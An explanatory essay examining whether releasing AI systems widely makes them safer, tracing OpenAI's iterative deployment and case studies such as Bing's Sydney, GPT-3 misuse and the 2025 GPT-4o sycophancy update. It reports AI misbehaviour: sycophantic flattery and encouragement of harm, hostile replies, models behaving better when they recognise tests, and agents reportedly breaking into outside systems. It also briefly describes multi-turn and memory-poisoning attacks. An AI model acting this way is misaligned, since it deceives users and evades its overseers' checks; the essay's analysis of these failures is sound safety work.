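# Does giving AI systems to millions of ordinary users make them safer?

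## What exactly is claimed, and where did the idea come from?

Wide early deployment means that a developer releases an AI system to the general public soon after building it, before anyone understands its faults well. Some AI developers, above all OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argue that this makes AI safer. They say that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a new system, and that real users run into faults the laboratory missed, which the developer can then correct to make the next system better. These developers also say that early release lets society get used to the technology gradually. Critics answer that wide release also helps people who want to do harm, that ordinary users cannot see the most serious faults, and that a release is hard to undo.

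ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, as the news site Tech.eu reported at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, or roughly one in seven people worldwide. With that many users, a fault that affects one in a hundred thousand in a given week affects 12,000 people. Somebody may notice the fault in any of these cases, but only after it has affected the user.

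Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the claim plainly in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarised in *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026). According to that summary, OpenAI gets each generation of models to a hundred million users or more as fast as it can, and watches for security holes and for alignment failures, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers or users intend. Altman does not think anyone can solve the problem by cutting off contact with reality. He added that the predicted end of the world has not come and that forecasters should take note.

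"Safer" here means safer than some alternative. A developer could instead keep the system inside the company, give it to a few thousand vetted testers, or release it to everyone a year later. Evidence that public release is safer than keeping the system inside the company does not show that it is safer than giving it to vetted testers.

### Four choices inside one release

When developers release an AI system, they decide how many people get access, how early, in what form, and to how capable a system. People often argue about "release" as if these were a single decision.

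The form of access has the most settled vocabulary. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps, and uses the time between them to watch for misuse and study possible harms.
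- Hosted: people use the model through a website or an app, typing something in and getting something back. ChatGPT began this way.
- Programming interface (API): outside programmers connect their own software to the model. They can do and study more than a visitor to a website can, while the developer can still track and limit their use.
- Downloadable: outsiders can obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, and run the model themselves.
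- Fully open: the training data, the code and the documentation are public too.

Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it concerns timing, and a developer can stage the release of a hosted model as easily as a downloadable one. For safety, the important line on the scale is between access through a programming interface and downloadable weights. Up to that line, the model is hosted, which means it runs on the developer's computers and the developer can watch its use, change it or withdraw it. Once anyone may download the weights, it is an open-weight model, which outsiders can alter and nobody can recall. Developers do not always control when a model becomes downloadable. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form first, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

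Whether an AI model is open or closed is a poor guide to how many people use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguished whether a system is available from whether people can in practice use it. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Using a closed model through a free chat page takes only a browser. They argued that when more people can use a system, more people benefit but there are also more potential attackers, and that the number of people with access also affects how well the developer can step in when something goes wrong.

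Timing and capability also vary independently. A developer may test a system for a week or a year before releasing it to the public, whether the system writes passable essays or could help somebody design a pathogen. A finding about one of the four choices therefore can't be applied to the others without further argument. For example, we can't infer anything about open weights from the fact that OpenAI can repair a hosted chatbot overnight.

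### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The history begins in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed in. It could stay coherent for about a page, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for withholding the model. It was concerned about misleading news stories, impersonation, faked social media posts, and spam. It released only a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters by its later count. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

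In May OpenAI followed its refusal with a plan it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions and allow time after each to assess the effects. That month it released a version with 355 million parameters and gave the larger ones to selected partners. To decide, it considered how easily people could use each size to produce coherent text, how soon others would build the same thing, and what use it could observe "in the wild".

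In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and reported what it had learned so far. Researchers at Cornell University had shown people articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI also said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and warned that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the new version, could still change its plans. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one of the people who replicated the model, Conor Leahy, announced plans to publish a copy openly.

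The full model followed in November. By then Cornell had measured the credibility of the model's output on a ten-point scale, with scores of 6.07 for the medium version, 6.72 for the large one and 6.91 for the largest. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Anyone could run the published versions privately, so OpenAI had no logs of how they were used.

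When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it changed the form of access by keeping the model on its own computers and letting outside companies use it through a programming interface (API). Because OpenAI did not know what people would build with its models, it thought it "inherently safer to release them via an API and broaden access over time", in a passage quoted by VentureBeat. It said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam, and that working with partners would teach it how to deploy future systems safely. In the same announcement, OpenAI also gave a financial motive, that commercial products pay for research. Its adoption of the safety argument is therefore weak evidence for the argument, because the company had reason to release the model either way.

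OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, presenting it as a research release and "the latest step" in its iterative deployment, the practice of releasing steadily more capable systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. ChatGPT's safeguards drew on lessons from GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. According to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Staff who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million came within five days, so although OpenAI had increased capability in steps, the number of users grew in a single jump that its staff had not foreseen.

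### How OpenAI has stated the case since 2023

The fullest early statement of the idea is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to such systems is better than a sudden one because it lets people and institutions adapt, and regulators act, "while the stakes are relatively low". It also argued that because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, planning in a vacuum does not work well, and a developer needs "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Deploying weaker versions first, in its view, should reduce the number of situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if deployment came to do more harm than good, by empowering malicious actors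 or speeding up an unsafe race.

Two years later, the company explained why it had come to think this way. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views of AI progress. On the discontinuous view, AI jumps suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world. Lessons from today's systems are then of little use except as a rehearsal, and it makes sense to treat these systems with more caution than their power warrants. On the continuous view, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said that it used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one, a choice that many researchers dispute. It also named cases in which it would restrict access. It might deploy a risky model only in a constrained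 environment or only to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out". He wrote that OpenAI also has to build safe systems and do technical work on alignment, and that there might be periods when it would need to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI does not give a measurable point at which such a period would begin, either here or in the two earlier statements, although in 2025 it referred hard trade-offs to its separate Preparedness Framework.

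By the autumn of 2026 Altman was defending how deployment had gone as well as the theory behind it. "It has all gone quite well so far," he told Axios (2026) in September, while granting that the challenge grows as models become more capable. On 18 November he spoke at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. According to the newspaper's report, relayed by the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents had gone out of control in the preceding months and broken into government systems and those of several companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Altman described these incidents as part of learning. He said that OpenAI deploys iteratively and that facing reality is the only way it knows to make the technology safe. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that he also deplored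 the race between companies there and called for "more caution, not less caution".

This defence makes it hard to say what would count against the strategy, because it treats smooth releases as evidence that the strategy works and break-ins as lessons the strategy has yielded. To test the claim, we would need to know whether OpenAI learned something from the break-ins that it could not have learned with less harm, and whether its next agents behaved better as a result.

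### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

OpenAI's account of how it handled GPT-2 is disputed. In 2025 the company cited the release as an example of the outsized caution that belongs to the discontinuous picture. In *Our principles*, Altman called the fear "a misplaced worry" that nonetheless led the company to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the release, objected to the 2025 account. Nolan (2025) collected the exchange in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage argued that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of this rested on the idea that AGI would arrive in a jump.

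The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. The dangers OpenAI listed were spam, impersonation and fake news, which can worry someone with no view on how AGI will arrive. From May onwards, the company released a version, studied the effects and then decided on the next, as it now recommends. Each version was also more capable than the last, so the release fits the later definition of iterative deployment rather well. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its own report that the process was worth repeating. But "100%" is a bit strong, because in February there was no schedule of stages, only a decision to withhold the model and a promise to discuss the matter again in six months. Brundage co-wrote the announcement and the May update, so he has first-hand knowledge but also a reputation at stake.

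This matters for more than deciding who gets credit for the idea. Brundage complained that the new history sets a burden of proof under which people who worry must produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that the insurance was wasted. Delaying a text generator by nine months was also a small sacrifice. Altman's own principles include "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, which is a fair description of what OpenAI did in 2019.

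### The argument as six premises

OpenAI does not set out its reasoning as a list, but its statements contain something close to each of the following.

1. Some faults appear only in real use. Developers must test their systems in the world, OpenAI wrote in 2025, "beyond laboratory experiments".
2. More users, and more varied ones, reveal more of these faults. Altman's remark about a hundred million users depends on this. OpenAI's written statements argue mostly for deployment as such, and much less for any particular number of people.
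3. Somebody recognises the faults as faults, and word of them reaches the developer. At ChatGPT's launch OpenAI was "eager to collect user feedback" for this purpose.
4. The developer corrects the faults in time, which is why OpenAI insists on a tight feedback loop.
5. The harm done in the meantime stays bounded. Altman has said that the world must accept some "bad things" from AI but not catastrophic risks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*. To Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, the approach amounts to "reckless experimenting on the public", as Nolan reported.
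6. The lessons carry over to more capable systems. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, and doubted that this describes OpenAI's.

The claim probably needs more than a yes or no answer, because it depends on a series of premises that can all hold for one kind of fault but not for another. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case. The user may well find out and complain, the developer can retrain the model, and the damage is usually limited. But if a model gives somebody a workable plan for a biological weapon, the only user who knows doesn't want to report it, and even one successful attack may be too many.

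Only the premise about numbers requires a large number of users. Someone who rejects it can accept the other five and still favour iterative deployment, with a few thousand vetted users at each step. The premise about correction rests on an unstated assumption that the developer hosts the model, since a developer cannot repair copies that other people have downloaded. Even if all six premises hold, they establish only that the developer learns something useful from release and that the harm is limited. Whether AI is safer on balance depends on how much harm the release does and how much of the same lesson the developer would have learned from a smaller or later one.

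### The separate argument from power and resilience

OpenAI has another argument for wide access, which doesn't depend on users reporting faults. The company holds that control of very capable AI by a few companies is dangerous in itself, and that a society that has lived with each level of AI is better prepared for the next. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, Altman said at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that spreading AI widely is essential for safety, while centralising it risks ruin. *Our principles* calls society's preparedness "resilience", meaning its ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. One of Altman's examples is using models to secure open-source software as they get better at hacking.

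This argument and the one about faults both support giving AI to many users, but they support different forms of access. A developer trying to find and repair faults wants to host the model, keep good logs and be able to change it overnight. Open weights, which no company can take back, spread power further. Solaiman pointed out that a developer that controls access continues to make the critical decisions. This remains true when a hosted chatbot has a billion users.

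## Why would use by millions reveal faults that testing misses?

Before a release, developers test a model on prepared questions and hire experts to provoke failures. OpenAI argues that this testing cannot find every fault, and that a larger and more varied public finds more of the rest. There is good evidence that testing misses faults, but it misses them for different reasons, and only some of the missed faults require millions of users to find.

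### What tests miss

Some faults are so rare that testing is likely to miss them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million conversations. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Over three million conversations, the chance is 95%. (In general, a fault with probability p per conversation appears at least once in n conversations with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.) According to *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), software engineers have known a version of this rule since at least 1989. To get a routine's failure rate down to one in a billion, they have to test it about a billion times.

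A developer could run three million test conversations by having one model question another, but running more conversations doesn't help much if they all draw on the same few people's ideas. A million test questions about chemistry will not reveal a fault that appears only when somebody asks for help with a will in Welsh. For finding faults of this sort, the variety of the public matters more than its size. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

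Other faults build up over time. Many tests consist of one question and one graded answer. Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026) that a system can pass such tests and still fail over a long exchange. An attacker can spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages, or plant something misleading in a chatbot's memory that steers it weeks later. Their paper is a perspective piece with no measurements of its own, but it draws on experiments in which attackers succeeded over many turns. Testers can simulate long exchanges, but they can hardly know what six months of daily conversation with a real person would look like. A developer that releases its model to a hundred million people and looks only at the first day's logs can't know either. It might learn more about these faults by following a few thousand users for half a year.

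A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests. A little over half did, and the rest came from real use. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model scored highest.

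A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily do so unprompted, or act on it, but there is some evidence that models do act on it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being in a test, and the model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

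Real use avoids this problem because there is no test to recognise. But the users don't have to be the public. A developer's own staff give models real work, and developers can use conversations with earlier models to test new ones. In one technique that Li and colleagues examined, the tester takes a real conversation, deletes the last reply and has the new model write it instead. The result is more realistic than an invented test, but some of the old model's style remains. Even after a new model had rewritten the last nine messages, the identity of the original model explained about a tenth of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed.

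### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures from a modest test. If a developer could do this, it would have less need of the public to find them. An ordinary test records whether a model's single answer to a question was harmful. But a model that refuses a dangerous question 999 times may answer it the thousandth time, so a single refusal doesn't show how likely a harmful answer is. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated this likelihood for each question, which they call its elicitation probability. They could do so by asking the same question many times, but in most of their experiments they saved computation by reading the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's calculations.

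They then looked only at the most dangerous questions. With 1,000 test questions, a developer can see how dangerous the worst one in 100 and the worst one in 1,000 are. If the danger grows in a regular way, the developer can extend the pattern to the worst one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues gave each question a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability, so a higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests that the top score among n questions should rise in a straight line with log n. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and read off the value for a much larger n.

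To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 outputs related to dangerous chemicals and biological agents, then asked several Claude models from 2024 those questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single question is reliably dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many attempts.

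An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is much better than the zero that an ordinary test would report. This weakens the premise that faults appear only in real use, for rare failures of a known kind. But the developer has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method cannot find a fault that nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over three orders of magnitude at most, whereas going from a thousand test questions to a billion real ones takes six. They also drew the test questions and the "deployment" questions from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failure. They suggest getting realistic questions from records of past use or from a small beta test, which is itself a limited release.

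### What a wider release buys

Suppose the developer misses the one-in-a-million fault and releases the model with it, and users report one in every 1,000 failures. On average, the fault will then cause 1,000 failures by the time the developer first hears of it, including the one reported. Having more users doesn't change this average, but it makes the failures happen sooner.

The table compares a release that handles a billion conversations a day with one that handles ten million. In both cases, the developer repairs the fault four days after the first report.

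| | A billion conversations a day | Ten million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average wait for the first report | 1 day | 100 days |
| Failures up to the first report | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Further failures during the repair | 4,000 | 40 |
| Total failures | 5,000 | 1,040 |

The wide release finds the fault 99 days sooner but leads to almost 4,000 additional failures during the repair. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each failure does. Five thousand invented book titles are a nuisance, and the developer may be glad to have found the fault three months early. But nobody would accept 5,000 cases of serious harm to find a fault sooner if 1,040 would have revealed it.

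The saving also depends on how long the limited release lasts. A developer that starts with a hundredth of the traffic and releases widely after a month has only about a one-in-four chance of hearing about the fault before then. If it doesn't hear, the wide release will still have the fault.

With traffic this heavy, faster repairs prevent more failures than better reporting does. Cutting the repair from four days to one prevents 3,000 failures, while persuading every affected user to report prevents only 999. At a hundredth of the traffic, reporting matters far more. A group that produces so little traffic can still report a fault as quickly as the whole public if it reports one failure in ten. The first report again arrives after a day on average, when only ten failures have happened. Vetted testers who know that reporting is their job might manage this, although they would have to use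 the model a great deal.

These figures rest on several assumptions, and some of them are shaky:

- **Failures are independent and equally likely in every conversation.** In practice they often come in bursts. Somebody posts a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave and thousands of people try it, or a faulty update changes the model's behaviour for everyone at once.
- **The smaller group resembles the larger one.** If the fault appears only in a language that nobody in the smaller group speaks, the wait for a first report there is infinite.
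- **One report is enough.** A developer with a billion users receives heaps of complaints, and a single odd conversation that its engineers cannot reproduce will probably not trigger a repair.
- **Users report one failure in 1,000.** The real share must vary enormously with the fault, and it falls to zero when users cannot tell that anything went wrong.

The argument for large numbers of users is most affected by the assumption that a single report is enough for the developer to act. Suppose the developer acts only after ten matching reports. The wide release would collect these in ten days on average, and the smaller one in 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Developers now replace their models much sooner than that, so a small release might never gather enough evidence about the fault. This seems to be the strongest argument for very large numbers of users. It applies to faults that are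 rare, that users can recognise, and that do little harm each time. The harm must be small because the fault will already have caused 10,000 failures by the tenth report.

### Do many eyes make bugs shallow?

Open-source programmers, who publish their code for anyone to read, have a similar premise about numbers. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," meaning that if enough people look, any given flaw will be easy for somebody to see.

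Maillart and colleagues tested the idea on bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each security flaw they report. Across 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne, a doubling in the number of researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many flaws found. Each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for the theory that every researcher brings a particular mix of skills and habits, so a newcomer sees things that a veteran of the programme misses. They advise companies to keep recruiting new people instead of holding on to the best performers.

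This supports the idea that numbers and variety help, but it does not show that adding people causes more finds, because programmes with more flaws or better pay presumably attract more researchers. The data also came from rewards that companies had paid, so people who searched and found nothing may well be missing from the count. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch, and researchers moved on to newer programmes where there were still easy flaws to find.

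Above all, bounty hunters are skilled people who search for flaws on purpose. The Heartbleed flaw shows how little ordinary use can do to reveal a fault. It was in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it let an attacker read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Hundreds of millions of people relied on OpenSSL every day, mostly without knowing it, but the flaw survived for about two years, until researchers at Google and at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon independently found it in 2014. Users saw no sign of the flaw, and very few people were reading the code, although it was public.

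Chatbot users inspect a model's output by reading it, whereas people browsing a website don't inspect its encryption. But most chatbot users want a recipe or a cover letter. They aren't looking for faults, and nobody pays them to report any. The slope that Maillart and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to how many faults the next hundred million ordinary users will reveal.

### How word of a fault reaches the developer

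Developers can learn from a failure only once they hear about it. The quickest way for users to report one is the rating button under a chatbot's reply. A rating takes one click, and the developer can tie it to the exact conversation, but it mostly records whether the user liked the answer. A written complaint gives more detail about what went wrong, but far fewer people write one, and staff have to work out that forty differently worded messages describe the same fault.

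Social media can alert a developer to a fault within hours, as one user posts a screenshot and others try the same prompt and confirm that the failure is real and repeatable. People who want to exploit the fault learn about it at the same time. Funny or shocking faults are more likely to spread this way, while a subtle error in a tax calculation is unlikely to attract attention. Bug bounties bring more careful reports from people who have an incentive to keep quiet until the developer has fixed the problem, but they cover only the faults that the developer has offered to pay for.

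None of these routes works if the user stays silent, so developers of hosted models also monitor for abuse with classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of forbidden use. These can catch a user who gets dangerous instructions and would never report it. But like tests, they are designed to find problems that someone has already thought of.

Analysing the logs as a whole can turn up things that nobody was looking for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system with which Anthropic does this without having staff read through everyone's chats. It works as follows:

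1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and notes features such as its topic and language, leaving out private details.
2. The system turns the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster.
4. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones, which analysts explore on a kind of map.

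When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, it put 94% in the right category. In real chats, it also found abuse that no user could have reported. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic. Each conversation was harmless and broke no rule, but the accounts turned out to be an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them.

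Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes, and had wrongly classed the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as dangerous. When Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on the computer-use sessions because it doubted it had foreseen every risk.

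Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. Running it on a billion conversations a day would cost roughly $490,000 a day, so a developer would normally take a sample. But a sample of a million conversations contains, on average, one instance of the one-in-a-million fault, and Clio looks for patterns that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues say it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In ordinary runs, it also discards small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can still leak from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. Anthropic lifts that restriction for safety investigations, but a single odd conversation still wouldn't form a pattern for Clio to find.

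Log analysis also misses what happens after a conversation ends. If a user follows bad medical advice and ends up in hospital, the log contains only a polite exchange that ends with the user's thanks. The user knows the outcome and the developer has the records of everyone else's chats, but neither can easily combine this information.

Each user of a hosted model sees only their own conversations, and only the developer can see anything close to all of them. A user who gets a strange answer can't tell whether that happens one time in ten or one time in ten million. Outside researchers can't tell either unless the developer publishes what it knows, and developers publish little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, although over half of the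 criteria were new and some of the others were stricter. On average, companies earned 25% of the available points for data about usage and 29% for impact, which includes who uses the model and in which products. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

The average score for monitoring after release was 43%, and OpenAI scored higher, with five points out of seven. Most of those points are for explaining how outsiders can report a problem or for disclosing incidents. OpenAI earned one point out of five on usage data and one out of seven on impact. The calculation in the table above requires the amount of traffic, the share of failures that users report and the time a repair takes. Hardly anyone outside the company could supply those numbers for a real fault in a real chatbot, so the public largely has to trust a developer's claim that wide use is making its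 models safer.

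## What has wide release in fact brought to light?

OpenAI, Microsoft, journalists or academic researchers have published enough about a few faults to show who noticed them first, how long they took to fix and roughly how many people ran into them in the meantime. These cases can show what wide release contributed when a fault came to light, and whether a smaller release would have done the same. They are a biased sample for judging how often wide release works, because a fault that nobody recognises leaves no case to study.

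### Misuse of GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

Before OpenAI offered GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020, it prepared mainly for political disinformation, and it later prepared for malware written with its programming model Codex. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI's review after almost two years, reports that the company had caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3. They were using it for a much wider range of purposes than OpenAI had planned for, including producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

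Past influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the limit had little effect on violations. It came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be more dangerous.

This is good evidence that real use can teach a developer things that earlier research did not, but poor evidence that a large public helps, because for most of the period OpenAI was learning from a small group. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and programmers had to join a waiting list that OpenAI dropped only shortly before the review, once it felt more confident of catching misuse.

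OpenAI found these problems through its own monitoring. The users did not report them, since spammers have no reason to report their own misuse. OpenAI admitted that it was slow to act where it had no clear policy, but gave no figures for how long the misuse lasted or how many people received the spam.

### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in early February 2023. The release was a limited preview, though it covered people in 169 countries. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot had turned hostile or strange. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

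Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reviewed the first week and traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which the model could lose track of which question it was answering or pick up the tone of a user who was provoking it. On 17 February, about ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped chats at five questions per session and 50 per day. This barely affected most people, as only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 or more messages. The cap stopped users from reaching the fault but did not remove it from the model. Users objected, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six and 60 and planned to raise them further, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

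Public release may not deserve the credit for finding this fault, because a much smaller trial seems to have turned it up already. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Willison (2023) notes in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that this was a week before ChatGPT was released to the public. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled those Roose and others later received. Microsoft said that its tests in India had used earlier models.

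The prediction that nobody would listen was fairly accurate. A customer service representative replied that she was not sure she understood the post. After the launch, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year without a complaint of this kind. He later conceded that his staff seemed to have missed some (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

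A smaller group therefore found the fault more than two months before the launch. Scott's remark about the lab doesn't apply here, because these were ordinary people in a limited trial. The information didn't get from the forum to the engineers. The larger release added publicity, and Microsoft could not overlook the front page of the New York Times as it could a forum post. The rating buttons would not have alerted Microsoft either, because 71% of the ratings that users gave Bing's answers in the first week were positive.

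### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of the truth or their own good. The model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for encouragement and received it.

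In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on an excessive focus on short-term feedback, and it gave the details a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, a model writes replies, various signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings should have alerted OpenAI to a fault, but they probably helped cause this one, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new score and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

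The company had checked the update before launch. Results from its prepared tests, which it calls offline evaluations, generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The only doubts came from expert testers, who chat at length with each new model. Some of them thought the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

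OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update based on a feeling, even though all the numbers were good. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account may be slightly too favourable to the company. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries), reported that the team responsible for the chatbot's behaviour had found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Four employees cited in the investigation, as reprinted by Khaleej Times, said that users in the trial had preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. If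 this reporting is right, the team had identified the fault and the company overruled the team's warning. On either account, a few people had noticed something wrong before the public had access.

Once the update was out, things moved quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release and completed it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching users' feedback and its own data, it concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which reduced the flattery.
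- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI fully withdrew the update about five days after first releasing it, which is fast compared with almost any other product and was possible only because OpenAI hosts the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update probably still reached hundreds of millions of people. The repair was also incomplete. The Decoder reported that the March version OpenAI restored had its own problems with sycophancy.

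The expert testers, a smaller group, had already found the fault, at least in part. The trial users encountered it too, but OpenAI was measuring whether they were pleased, and flattery pleases people. A trial a thousand times larger would only have measured their satisfaction more precisely. On the weekend of the launch, a great many people complained in words, and some of them posted examples.

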